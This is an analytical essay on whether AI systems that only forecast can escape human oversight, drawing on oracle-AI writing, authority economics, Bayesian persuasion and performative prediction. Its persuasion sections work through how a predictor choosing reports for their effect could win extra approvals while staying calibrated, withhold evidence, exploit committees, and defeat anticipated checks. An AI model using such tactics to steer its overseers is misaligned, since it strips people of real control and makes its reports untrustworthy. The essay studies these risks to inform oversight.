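# Prediction Without Command: Whether an AI That Only Models Outcomes Can Escape Human Oversight

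## What separates a command, a recommendation and a prediction?

Much of the AI that institutions use makes no decisions. A bank's model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, or a river authority's model estimates the chance of a flood, and a loan officer or a mayor decides what to do. Other AI systems act, for example by sending emails, moving money or steering cars. Some people who worry about losing control of very capable AI have long hoped that systems which only forecast will be easier to control than systems which act, since a forecast has no effect until somebody believes it. The standard objection is that somebody usually does believe it, and that supplying the beliefs behind a decision can amount to making much of the decision.

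An AI can contribute to a decision in at least five ways, though both sides tend to speak as if there were only two, "the AI deciding" and "the AI advising." A hospital with one free intensive-care bed illustrates all five.

### One bed, five arrangements

Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed free tonight and two patients who could use it, a woman of 71 with pneumonia and a man of 54 who is doing badly after surgery. On the ward, she has a 40% chance of surviving and he has a 70% chance. Intensive care would raise her chance to 50% and his to 90%. Suppose also that the hospital has a model that estimates all four figures correctly. Even with correct estimates, the hospital can use the model in five ways.

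| Arrangement | What the system outputs | Who chooses | What people can refuse | What an overseer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A transfer order for the man | Nobody on the night; designers and managers chose the system's goal earlier | The transfer, but only once the man is in the bed | Every transfer, with the output that caused it |
| Recommendation | "Give the man the bed" | The doctor, who approves or rejects | The recommendation, before anything happens | The recommendation, the decision, and how often they match |
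| Score with a cut-off | Risk of death on the ward: woman 0.6, man 0.3. A hospital rule gives the bed to a patient above 0.5 | The committee that set the rule, months ago | The rule, at the committee's next meeting; on the night, nothing | The scores, the rule and later deaths |
| Option forecast | Survival with the bed and without it: woman 50% and 40%, man 90% and 70% | The doctor | The figures, or the conclusion they suggest | The forecasts, the decision, and the outcome of the option the doctor took |
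| Bare forecast | Survival under ordinary ward care: woman 40%, man 70% | The doctor | The figures; there is no proposal to refuse | Forecasts and outcomes, with no recorded link between forecast and decision |

When people fear machines in charge, they picture assignment, and it does leave the staff with nothing to do at the time except move the patient. It also leaves the best record of the five. Every transfer can be traced to an output, so an auditor who dislikes the pattern of transfers can examine the outputs that produced it.

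With a recommendation, the doctor can stop a mistake before it happens, which is a large gain. But the auditor has to interpret figures such as "doctors approved 96% of recommendations", which could come from attentive doctors working with a good system or from tired doctors approving without checking.

The cut-off deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The software outputs only a probability, so its maker can truthfully call it a prediction tool. But the hospital has fixed in advance what follows from the number, so no person chooses anything between the score and the bed. If staff may override the rule, the arrangement is in effect a recommendation. The cut-off also gives the bed to the woman, whereas assignment gave it to the man. Her risk of dying on the ward is higher, but the bed would improve her chances less. Giving it to him yields 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 expected survivors, while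 giving it to her yields 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The model's estimates are the same in both cases, but the hospital asked for a different one.

An option forecast gives the doctor all four estimates. If she trusts them and wants as many survivors as possible, she can work out a recommendation by comparing how much the bed would improve each patient's chance of survival. But she may decide differently because she knows that the man has refused ventilation, or because she thinks that something besides the number of survivors matters. The overseer can check only one of the two forecasts about each patient, because if the man gets the bed, nobody learns how he would have done without it.

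A bare forecast contains nothing about who should get the bed. One doctor may read 40% as urgent and give the bed to the woman, while another may read it as a poor prospect and give the bed to the man. The forecast affects the decision, but it contains no proposal that anyone could reject. Unless the hospital records what the doctor read and how she reasoned, the file shows a forecast and a human decision with no link between them.

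### Predictors and agents

A *predictor* is a system whose only output is a statement about what is true or how likely something is. An *agent* is a system that selects its outputs because of the results they bring about. A chess program is a small-scale agent that chooses moves because they lead to wins. A flood model is a predictor. It calculates a 70% chance of flooding from rainfall and river gauge readings, and the calculation does not include whether the forecast will lead the town to evacuate.

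The AI industry uses "agent" a little differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, separates agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act "with direct effects on their environment". This definition depends on whether a system can do things like click, pay or send messages, not on how it selects its outputs. A system that outputs only probabilities is a predictor in what it outputs, but it is still an agent in its method if it selects those probabilities for what people will do after reading them.

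Another pair of terms describes the arrangement around the software. *Direct control* means that the system's output determines what happens without a person making a choice in between. *Predictive influence* means that the system changes what happens only by changing what people believe or expect. The option forecast and the bare forecast work by predictive influence. Assignment and the cut-off are both direct control, even though the system behind the cut-off is a pure predictor. A recommendation doesn't fit neatly into either category, but it is probably closer to predictive influence, since the doctor moves the man because she has come to believe that he should have the bed.

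The *Oracle AI* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that published much of the early writing on AI risk, draws similar distinctions among systems that only provide information. An advisor works out what people ought to do. A question-answerer gathers data and answers whatever people ask it. A predictor turns data into a probability distribution over future data. The entry adds that a question-answerer may be hard to tell from an advisor, as one would expect if they differ by only one component.

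### Where the hope came from

"Oracle" is the older word for an AI that only answers questions, and the LessWrong entry credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (2005) described two attractions of an oracle, though he said he had no settled opinion. Its goal seemed easier to specify. Engineers would have to write down something like "find the most accurate answer you can within five seconds, using these circuits and these sources, and print it on ten pages", which is much simpler than specifying how to remake the world as humanity would wish. People could also consult an oracle about cancer drugs, or about how to build more ambitious AI safely, before anyone launched a system that might transform the world.

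Michael Wilson had already raised the main objection in the message Bostrom was replying to. Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than the alternatives then under discussion, but he warned that anyone who asks it for a plan of action allows it to optimise reality "using you as intermediary". Bostrom replied in part that a person foolish enough to ask an oracle dangerous questions would presumably build a dangerous AI directly if they had no oracle. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) added in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a machine that finds superhuman answers needs goals of some kind to guide its search, and that people are not secure against what such a machine might tell them.

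*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the proposal in technical detail. It defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and concludes that even this narrow design is hard to control but would probably be safer than an AI free to act. Stuart Armstrong's follow-up, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, makes the stronger claim that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs, though it lists among their dangers that people might become dependent on them.

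Calling an oracle "strictly safer" than an AI with other means of acting is defensible in one sense, because the second AI could also do anything to people by talking that the oracle could. But this leaves out how people would use the two systems. A hospital that would never let an AI agent assign its beds might well assign them automatically according to a predictive score.

### Who really decides

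The hope depends on the person who chooses whether to act on the AI's answer. Economists had studied how much such a person actually decides in firms well before Bostrom's message. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions.

A manager who must approve every investment an analyst proposes can overrule him whenever she likes. She does so when she has studied the proposal and prefers something else. When she hasn't studied it, overruling him means choosing blindly among projects, some of which would be ruinous, so she approves his proposal as long as his aims are close enough to hers. In those cases the analyst has real authority but no formal authority.

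Aghion and Tirole put this into a small model. The manager learns enough to judge for herself with probability $E$, and the analyst does so with probability $e$. Her favourite project earns her $B$. His favourite earns her $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her own research, she can expect

$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

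Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has time to study one file in five ($E = 0.2$) and that he nearly always finds out what he needs ($e = 0.9$). His choice then goes through 72% of the time and hers 20% of the time; in the remaining 8% neither of them knows enough and nothing happens. Even if their interests are poorly aligned, with $\alpha = 0.3$, her policy of signing brings her $0.416B$, against $0.2B$ if she rejected every file she had not studied. So a fully rational manager with an intact right of veto, who is neither lazy nor gullible, still hands most decisions to someone who serves her poorly.

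Aghion and Tirole list several circumstances that shift real authority further towards the subordinate, including a superior with too many activities to oversee, a decision too urgent to investigate properly, and several superiors who must all agree before stepping in. They mention thesis jury members who wait for the finished document before getting involved and then have little choice but to accept it. Overload and urgency are both common on a night shift in intensive care.

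A recommendation system fits the analyst's role directly. A forecast can fit it too, even though it proposes nothing. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify on receipt, from soft information, which she cannot, and treat soft information as a pure suggestion about what to choose. A doctor at three in the morning cannot verify "90% with the bed, 70% without", so the forecast is soft to her. She can accept or reject it, but if she wants to maximise survivors, accepting it means moving the man. The analyst in the model also selects which of his findings to pass on. Whoever designs the doctor's screen makes a similar selection when choosing between a bare forecast and an option forecast, and that choice may well determine which patient gets the bed.

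The analogy is limited because the analyst has interests of his own, such as perks or career prospects, while a forecasting model may have none. If it has none, a low $\alpha$ would reflect error or a target that fits the doctor's purpose badly, such as risk of death when she cares about benefit. Real authority can pass to a system that has no aims. Experiments on *deference*, the adoption of a system's view in place of one's own judgement, are needed to show how far actual doctors and managers behave like the rational superior in the theoretical model.

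### Overseeing a system and controlling it

"Control" can also mean what people do to the system, and in this sense it is often confused with "oversight". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticize regulatory texts for relying on both words without distinguishing them. They reserve control for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives somebody a reason to prevent the next one. For an infusion pump, a fixed upper limit on the dose is control, and a monthly review of dosing errors is oversight. The two depend on each other, since oversight can prevent failures only by acting through some control. In ordinary use, and in most of the debate over predictors, *oversight* means watching and assessing a system's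 work with the ability to have it corrected or stopped.

Having a human in the loop guarantees neither. Manheim and Homewood argue that when a person's job is to approve a decision a computer has already made, the automated process has only a "veneer of human oversight". They say oversight requires the ability to detect failures, which requires some understanding of the system.

Predictions are harder to control, and their failures are harder to detect. Control requires either limits that someone can state in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. An engineer can block transfer orders that lack a doctor's signature, but it is much less clear what rule would block a misleading forecast of 70%. It is also hard to identify a bad forecast from a single case. If a patient dies after a forecast of 90% survival, the forecast may still have been right. To show that the forecasts were unreliable,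 someone would have to compare recorded forecasts with outcomes across many patients.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, refuse or stop what an AI system brings about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject focuses on active loss, in which systems undermine their overseers, and a footnote sets aside passive loss, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI. The Singapore Consensus includes both. This wider definition is more useful for predictors, because passive loss can happen without an AI disobeying anyone. Active loss also involves some skills that require only words, since the Safety Report's list of relevant capabilities includes deception, persuasion and inferring what people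 believe. The likelihood of loss of control remains disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios weakly plausible and supports continued monitoring, but its assessment concerns systems that act.

### Four ways to escape oversight

To ask whether a predictor can escape oversight is to ask several things at once, and the answers need not agree.

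A law on automated decisions clearly covers a system that makes assignments. It may or may not cover one that only gives a forecast for a doctor to read before making up her own mind. Lawyers argue over cases like the cut-off, which is presented as a prediction but has the effect of a decision.

A system may fall squarely within the rules while monitoring misses its effects. An inspector who tests the bare forecast for accuracy will find 40% and 70% both correct. That test would not reveal that doctors who treat the sickest patient first give up a tenth of an expected survivor each time they face this choice.

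The doctor, the auditor and the committee may all depend on the system they review, because its figures are their only information about the patients. If so, the hospital's three reviews are not independent of the system or of each other.

A system with no aims could escape oversight in any of these ways. Whether a predictor could steer people on purpose is a separate question, since training would have to produce a system that chooses its forecasts for their effect on what people do. If it did, the hospital could redraft its rules, log every forecast and hire independent reviewers, and the system might still choose its numbers with those reviewers in mind.

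## How much can a system achieve by supplying information alone?

Suppose, as a worst case, that training has produced a predictor that chooses its statements for their effect on a decision, and that the person deciding knows this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents an economic model of this situation for human persuaders. It shows that a persuader can still change the action of a rational person who understands that he chose the information to manipulate her. He can do so by a surprising amount, though he gets less than he would by giving orders.

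Their example has a prosecutor and a judge. The same arithmetic fits an official who approves or rejects building projects.

### Sixty approvals out of a hundred

Of every 100 projects the official reviews, 30 are sound. She can't tell which, and she approves a project only when she is at least 50% sure it is sound. The system can tell, and it chooses its reports to get as many approvals as possible. If it reported nothing, she would reject every project, because each has only a 30% chance of being sound. If it accurately reported which projects were sound, she would approve those 30. If it controlled the decisions directly, it would approve all 100.

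It can beat the truth by committing to a reporting rule that she knows. It labels every sound project "sound", and gives the same label to a fraction $q$ of the unsound ones. When she reads "sound", her belief that the project really is sound becomes

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7q}.$$

This stays at or above one half as long as $q$ is at most 3/7. At 3/7, the label goes to all 30 sound projects and to 30 of the 70 unsound ones. She approves all 60, even though she knows that most of the 100 projects are unsound.

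No other rule gets more than 60. A rational person's beliefs after hearing a report must average out to what she believed before it:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s=\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is her initial belief, $P(s)$ is how often she receives report $s$, and $\mu_s$ is her belief after it. If she approves a share $A$ of projects, and is at least $t$ sure of each, those projects alone contribute at least $At$ to the average. So $A$ cannot exceed $\mu_0/t$, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she insisted on being 90% sure, the ceiling would fall to 33%, barely above what honest reporting would give.

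Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging rule is the only restriction rationality places on her beliefs. They also show that a persuader who can commit does at least as well as one in any other communication game, so better rhetoric cannot raise the figure above 60 with this official.

The system's help does not make the official's decisions more accurate. If she rejected every project, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she correctly approves 30 and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70. A routine accuracy check would not reveal a problem either. The system could replace its labels with forecasts, giving 60 projects a 50% chance of being sound and the other 40 no chance. Half of the first group and none of the second are sound, so the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often projects turn out to be sound. To detect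 the problem, an auditor would have to know that the system could have identified which of the 60 were sound.

Forbidding the system to recommend anything would not help either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can achieve the same results by sending signals as by making recommendations that the listener always follows.

Different rules give very different results for the same 100 projects:

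| Situation | Approved | Unsound projects approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Official takes every label at face value | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| System bound to a rule she knows | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Same, but equally sound projects must get the same label | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| System may withhold proof but not lie | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Nobody can check the labels | 0 | 0 | 70 |

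### What scepticism is worth

If the official believes every "sound" label, the system labels everything sound and gets 100 approvals, as many as under direct control, even though she still has formal authority over every file. In this model, the gap of 40 projects between influence and control is due entirely to her scepticism.

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) reaches a related result through a thought experiment about firms. Formal control adds the most value where influence works worst, and a strategist with more credibility needs less formal control. An AI would therefore need the least formal authority in data-rich areas, where Gans assumes its analysis is best, and withholding that authority there would accomplish little.

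Real offices contain both trusting and sceptical officials. Suppose the system must use one rule for all of them. Under the 3/7 rule, everyone approves 60% of the time. If the system instead labels everything sound, trusting officials approve everything and sceptics approve nothing, so this policy gets more approvals only if trusting officials make more than 60% of the decisions. Below that level, the sceptics' presence protects their trusting colleagues, because the system gets more approvals by using the 3/7 rule. The protection disappears once the system can tell the two groups apart and adjust its reports to each.

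A second source of information can help an official check the system's advice, but a system that anticipates the check can undo much of the benefit. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies a person who combines an adviser's recommendation with an answer from her own AI assistant, without working out the adviser's strategy, while the adviser designs its recommendation to take this into account. Anticipation can also undo much of the benefit when the official is fully rational. Suppose she has a test that passes every sound project and catches one in three unsound ones. If the system has no information about the test, she catches 10 of the 30 unsound projects it labels sound, and her correct decisions rise from 70 to 80. If the system has that information, it labels 45 unsound projects sound instead of 30. She catches 15 of them, so she approves 60 projects and makes 70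 correct decisions, the same as without the test.

The ceiling also assumes that she already had a probability for everything the system might raise. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post about persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli doubts that anyone could define the set of possible states of the world in most real cases. If the system raises something she has never considered, she has no earlier belief for her new ones to average to. The 60% is probably best read as a limit for familiar, repeated decisions, such as loans or permits.

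### Why would the system keep to its rule?

Once the official trusts the label, the system could get more approvals by attaching it to everything. If nobody can check, she expects this and ignores the label. Economists call communication cheap talk when it carries no penalty and can't be verified. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) shows that under cheap talk, the prosecutor in the earlier example gets no convictions.

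So a system has to be bound to a rule before it can persuade a sceptic. Software is easier to bind than a prosecutor, since outsiders can run a fixed model on thousands of test files and work out its rule. But publishing the rule could raise the system's approvals from zero to 60 without making the official right more often, so publication helps her only if somebody can also demand a better rule.

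Publishing only the rate of "sound" labels may be enough to hold a system to its labelling rule. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) considers a persuader who can change anything except the overall proportion of each message. A system that values only the number of approvals gains nothing by swapping a sound project for an unsound one, so the 3/7 rule holds. But the paper's used-car seller would rather keep his good cars. He could pass 60 bad cars and fail all 30 good ones, along with 10 bad, and the published rate would still be 60%. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing. An overseer therefore learns little about the content of positive reports from their rate without knowing what the system gains from each kind of approval.

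Kamenica and Lin also show how a rule against arbitrary treatment would change the outcome. The 3/7 rule labels some unsound projects sound and others unsound, although they are equally bad. If the prosecutor must report identical cases identically, his best option is to reveal everything, and convictions fall to 30%. A regulator would have to define "identical" carefully, because a system could use application numbers, or another detail unrelated to soundness, to choose which 3/7 of the unsound projects to label sound.

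### Interests that partly agree

Cheap talk conveys no information in the approval example because the system favours approval whatever the truth is. Where interests overlap, it can convey some. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) show that an informed party whose interests differ from the listener's will, in effect, report only the range in which the truth lies, and that closer interests allow more informative reports.

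Suppose the right budget for a flood barrier is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 million, and the system's target is always 10 million above the right figure. If the system gave exact figures, the official would subtract 10 million, the system would gain by adding more, and the figures would stop being informative. The system can credibly report only whether the right figure is under or over 30 million. The official then spends the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65 million. When the right figure is exactly 30 million, the system's target is 40 million, which is equally far from both budgets, so the system never gains by reporting the wrong range. If its target were only 1 million above the right figure, it could credibly distinguish as many as seven ranges. If the gap were 25 million or more, nothing it said would carry any information.

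If the official could verify the reporting rule, the same system would do best by stating the exact figure. Her estimates must average 50 million under any rule, so the system cannot raise average spending, but exact reports keep spending close to its target in each case. Kamenica and Gentzkow find something similar for a lobbyist commissioning a study: how much the study should reveal does not depend on how extreme a policy he favors. Manipulation helped the system in the approval example because the official's decision changes at 50%, so the system could get the most projects approved by raising her estimate no higher than that.

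### Withholding without lying

A system may be unable to lie, because people can verify whatever it shows them, but still be free to leave things out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, shows that a listener who is suspicious enough can still learn the truth. Suppose that each project has a verified safety score from 1 to 10, and the system may show the score or say nothing. If it shows only the 10s, the official concludes that a project without a score has at most a 9. The system then gains by showing the 9s, then the 8s, and so on, until the official takes silence to mean the lowest score. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism", and the system's best response to it is full disclosure. If the system can show proof of soundness instead of scores, the official approves exactly the 30 sound projects.

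The argument holds only if the evidence exists regardless of what the system does. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a persuader who chooses which tests to run, sees the results privately, and may hide them but not misstate them. This persuader does as well as one who must report everything, so the official again grants 60 approvals. A ban on lying is therefore much less effective against a system that also decides what to investigate.

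The official also has to know when the system is withholding evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. When a test shows that his product is poor, he stays silent, and buyers cannot tell this from an inconclusive result. Suppose the official is reviewing 100 projects, 60 of them sound, and the system has proof either way for only 20, of which 12 are sound and 8 unsound. It gives her the proof for the 12 sound projects and reports nothing on the other 88. Since 48 of those 88 are sound, or 55%, she approves them all, including the 8 that the system could have proved unsound.

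Readers' limited attention also limits what disclosure can achieve. Milgrom models a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always presents the most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this by assuming that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown, but many readers of a dashboard probably don't. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats an algorithm's choice of which features of a case to show as this kind of persuasion, and distinguishes naive readers from sophisticated ones.

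### A committee instead of one official

Adding decision-makers can increase the system's influence. Suppose three officials vote on each project by majority, and the system sends each a private report. All three reports correctly label every sound project as sound. For 45 of the unsound projects, two of the three reports also say "sound", and the system rotates which two officials receive the false label. Each official then sees 30 sound projects and 30 unsound ones labeled "sound", and votes for all 60. The committee passes 75 projects, compared with 60 for a single official. With seven members the figure is about 82, and it approaches 90 as the committee grows. If all members read the same report, or if approval has to be unanimous, the figure falls back to 60.

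The trick fails against members who think about when their votes matter. Under this rule, a member's vote changes the outcome only when the project is unsound, so a member who noticed this would vote to reject it.

*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) describes a starker case, an election that a candidate is certain to win if messages are private but cannot win if they are public. In most organisations, communication falls somewhere between fully private and fully public. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) allows for overlapping channels and finds that a sender is less able to push two people's beliefs in opposite directions when what they see overlaps in certain ways. Comparing reports therefore gives colleagues some protection.

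### Choosing what reaches the desk

These figures assume that the official considers every project. Suppose instead that she has time for only 20 of the 100, and the system ranks them. It puts 20 of the 30 sound projects at the top, with complete and accurate files. She studies them thoroughly and correctly approves all 20. The system has still determined which 10 sound projects wait, and if it favours one contractor, that contractor's projects come first.

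Doubting the files won't help her, because they contain nothing false. She could ignore the ranking and draw 20 files at random, but then she would find only about 6 sound projects. She could protect herself and lose less by opening a few files from further down the list each month, which would at least show her what the ranking leaves out.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The 60% ceiling therefore applies to the choice of questions within a case, provided that the official knows what was asked. It does not apply to the choice of which cases and options to examine. For example, a town can receive accurate forecasts for a levee and a pumping station without anyone ever asking what would happen if forty households moved uphill.

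Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, call this kind of effect anticipatory influence, "the power to shape the information, options, and expectations" on which others act. *AI Power at Tempo* (2026), from the same series, lists ranking, routing, defaults, thresholds and queues as the means. In the latest version, Tumin and Edelmann argue that AI adds a fourth "face" of power, which operates before anyone deliberates.

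They compare it with three older accounts of power by political scientists. Robert Dahl looked at who prevails when people disagree over a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz looked at who controls the agenda, including which issues never come up. Steven Lukes looked at what shapes people's perceptions and preferences. The official's ranked list is a plain case of agenda control, which Bachrach and Baratz described in 1962.

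Tumin and Edelmann (2025) partly concede the point. They write that anticipatory influence alone is not a new face of power, but becomes one when systems can act on their forecasts, either autonomously or in close coordination with people. But a forecast that automatically triggers an action is direct control, like the hospital's cut-off score. The proposed fourth face therefore looks like agenda-setting in some cases and direct control in others, and it is hard to identify a separate kind of power.

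The case that ranking systems hold power is stronger on scale and responsibility. People can name and argue with a committee chair who sets an agenda, whereas a ranking system can set thousands of agendas a day, and organisations often deploy such systems without any formal policy review. Even so, a ranking gains power over decisions only where people work from it, and *AI Power at Tempo* counts among its failures cases where a system predicted accurately but the organisation failed to act suitably on the prediction.

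## How can a prediction change the outcome it predicts?

A bank's survival, an election result or a patient's recovery can depend on what people have heard about it, whereas the soundness of the hundred projects on the official's desk didn't depend on what the system reported. Researchers call a forecast a *performative prediction* when it changes the probability of the event it predicts. It is self-fulfilling when people's reactions bring the event about, and self-defeating when their reactions prevent it.

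### A rumour and its proof

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) introduced the term with a story about an imaginary bank, the Last National. In 1932 the bank was solvent and had plenty of assets it could quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday a rumour that it was insolvent brought an unusual queue to the tellers' windows. The queue alarmed other depositors, who joined it, and by the end of Thursday the bank was insolvent.

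Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads to behaviour which makes it true. Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit, but depositors who believed a rumour that their bank would collapse caused it to collapse. Whoever started the rumour could then point to the closed bank as proof. Merton called this a "reign of error", and he was more worried about racial prejudice than about banks. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, with few other jobs open to them, then accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation. Merton could tell cause from effect because strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions began admitting them.

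Merton's paper mentions self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, where he calls them "suicidal". For example, when drivers hear a traffic forecast that a road will be clear, they all take that road and it fills up.

### Can a published forecast still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never produce reliable forecasts of the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), whose *The Predictability of Social Events* distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones. Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon, who was studying election forecasts, showed that forecasters can allow for the effect of a public prediction and still have it come true.

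Suppose a road jams on 80% of holiday mornings when nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a forecast that gives the probability of a jam as $p$, some drivers stay away and the actual probability falls to $0.8 - 0.6p$. A forecast of 80% is correct if it stays private, but publishing it lowers the probability to 32%. A published forecast of 50% is correct, since $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. A prediction that is still correct after people react to it is called a *self-consistent prediction*, or fixed point.

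Let $R(p)$ be the probability of the event once people have heard the forecast $p$. Since $R(0)$ cannot be below 0 and $R(1)$ cannot be above 1, the difference $R(p) - p$ is at least zero when $p = 0$ and at most zero when $p = 1$. If $R$ has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some $p$, and that forecast is correct.

This proves that a correct forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find it, the forecaster would have to know $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast. In a richer model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

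How many different forecasts could prove correct once published depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers" if they do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Forecasting a higher chance of a jam keeps more of them off the road and lowers the actual chance, so only one forecast can match its own result. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Forecasting a higher chance of a run leads more of them to withdraw their money and raises the actual chance, so several different forecasts may each match their own result.

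### One bank, three correct forecasts

Take a bank that would fail with probability 0.2 if nobody announced anything. When a trusted forecaster announces a failure probability of $p$, depositors react, and the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

The 0.1 is the risk that remains even if the announcement reassures everybody. The rest of the risk comes from withdrawals, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off once most depositors have left.

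| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|
| No announcement | 20% |
| 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 85% | 85% |
| 100% | 90% |

Solving $f(p) = p$ gives three self-consistent predictions: 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854, or about 15%, 50% and 85%.

The middle one is unstable. Near 15% and 85%, the slope of $f$ is 0.6, so a small error in the announcement leads to a smaller one in the result. Near 50%, the slope is 1.2, so errors grow. Suppose a forecaster covers a long series of such banks and always announces the failure rate that her previous announcement produced. If she starts at exactly 50%, her announcement stays there. If she starts at 52%, it reaches 62% after ten revisions and 83% after twenty. If she starts at 48%, it falls to 38% and 17% after the same numbers of revisions.

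That is a good reason to avoid 50%, but it doesn't help her choose between 15% and 85%. An auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes would find either one exactly right, although the choice changes the bank's risk of failure by 71 percentage points. A forecaster who wanted the bank to survive would announce 15%, one who had bet against it would announce 85%, and neither would have to say anything false.

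She might try to stay neutral by publishing 20%, the chance of failure without any announcement, but publishing it changes the chance to 18%. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to this approach in general, because once somebody has read the answer, a forecast that assumes nobody read it "describes the wrong world". Heitzig also regards choosing among self-consistent answers as an act, even for a system that can only answer questions, and proposes a fixed rule under which the system reports a range. If depositors react to a range much as they would to some figure inside it, the rule would give 15% to 20% for this bank, where 20% is the chance without an announcement and 15% is the forecast she would reach by repeatedly revising that figure.

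Under this rule the system no longer chooses which forecast to report, but whoever adopts the rule has still chosen the calm outcome over the panic. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version, in which the report must include every self-consistent forecast. Here it would give a range of 15% to 85%, which is too wide to help a depositor much.

Another solution is to change how depositors react. If deposit insurance reduced the 0.8 in the formula to 0.2, only one self-consistent prediction would remain, at about 11%. Merton reports that an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations around the time of the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits. Insurance doesn't explain the whole drop, since other banking laws and the state of the economy also changed. But it does act directly on the cause of a run, because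 insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money in response to a forecast.

### Models that change their own data

Machine learning researchers normally assume that a model does not affect the source of its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its first example is a lender whose model rates an applicant as risky. The lender then charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

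They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when somebody deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss $\ell$, or error, on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Because $\theta$ appears twice, there are two ways to reduce this error. One is to fit the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The other is to move the data towards something easier to predict, which they call steering.

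The "best" model could therefore mean two things. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the data it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data that model would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast. The stable forecast is 75%, since heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is 83%, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly wrong but makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. Whether a predictor would have any reason to exaggerate this way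 depends on how its developers train and score it.

Institutions usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the loss meets certain mathematical conditions and the data do not react too strongly to the model. For the bank, with squared error as the loss, "too strongly" means a slope of 1 or more. The steepest slope is 1.2, so the guarantee does not apply, and three stable forecasts are possible. A forecast counts as stable if refitting on its results gives the same forecast again. The 50% forecast meets this definition, even though the smallest error would send retraining towards 15% or 85%.

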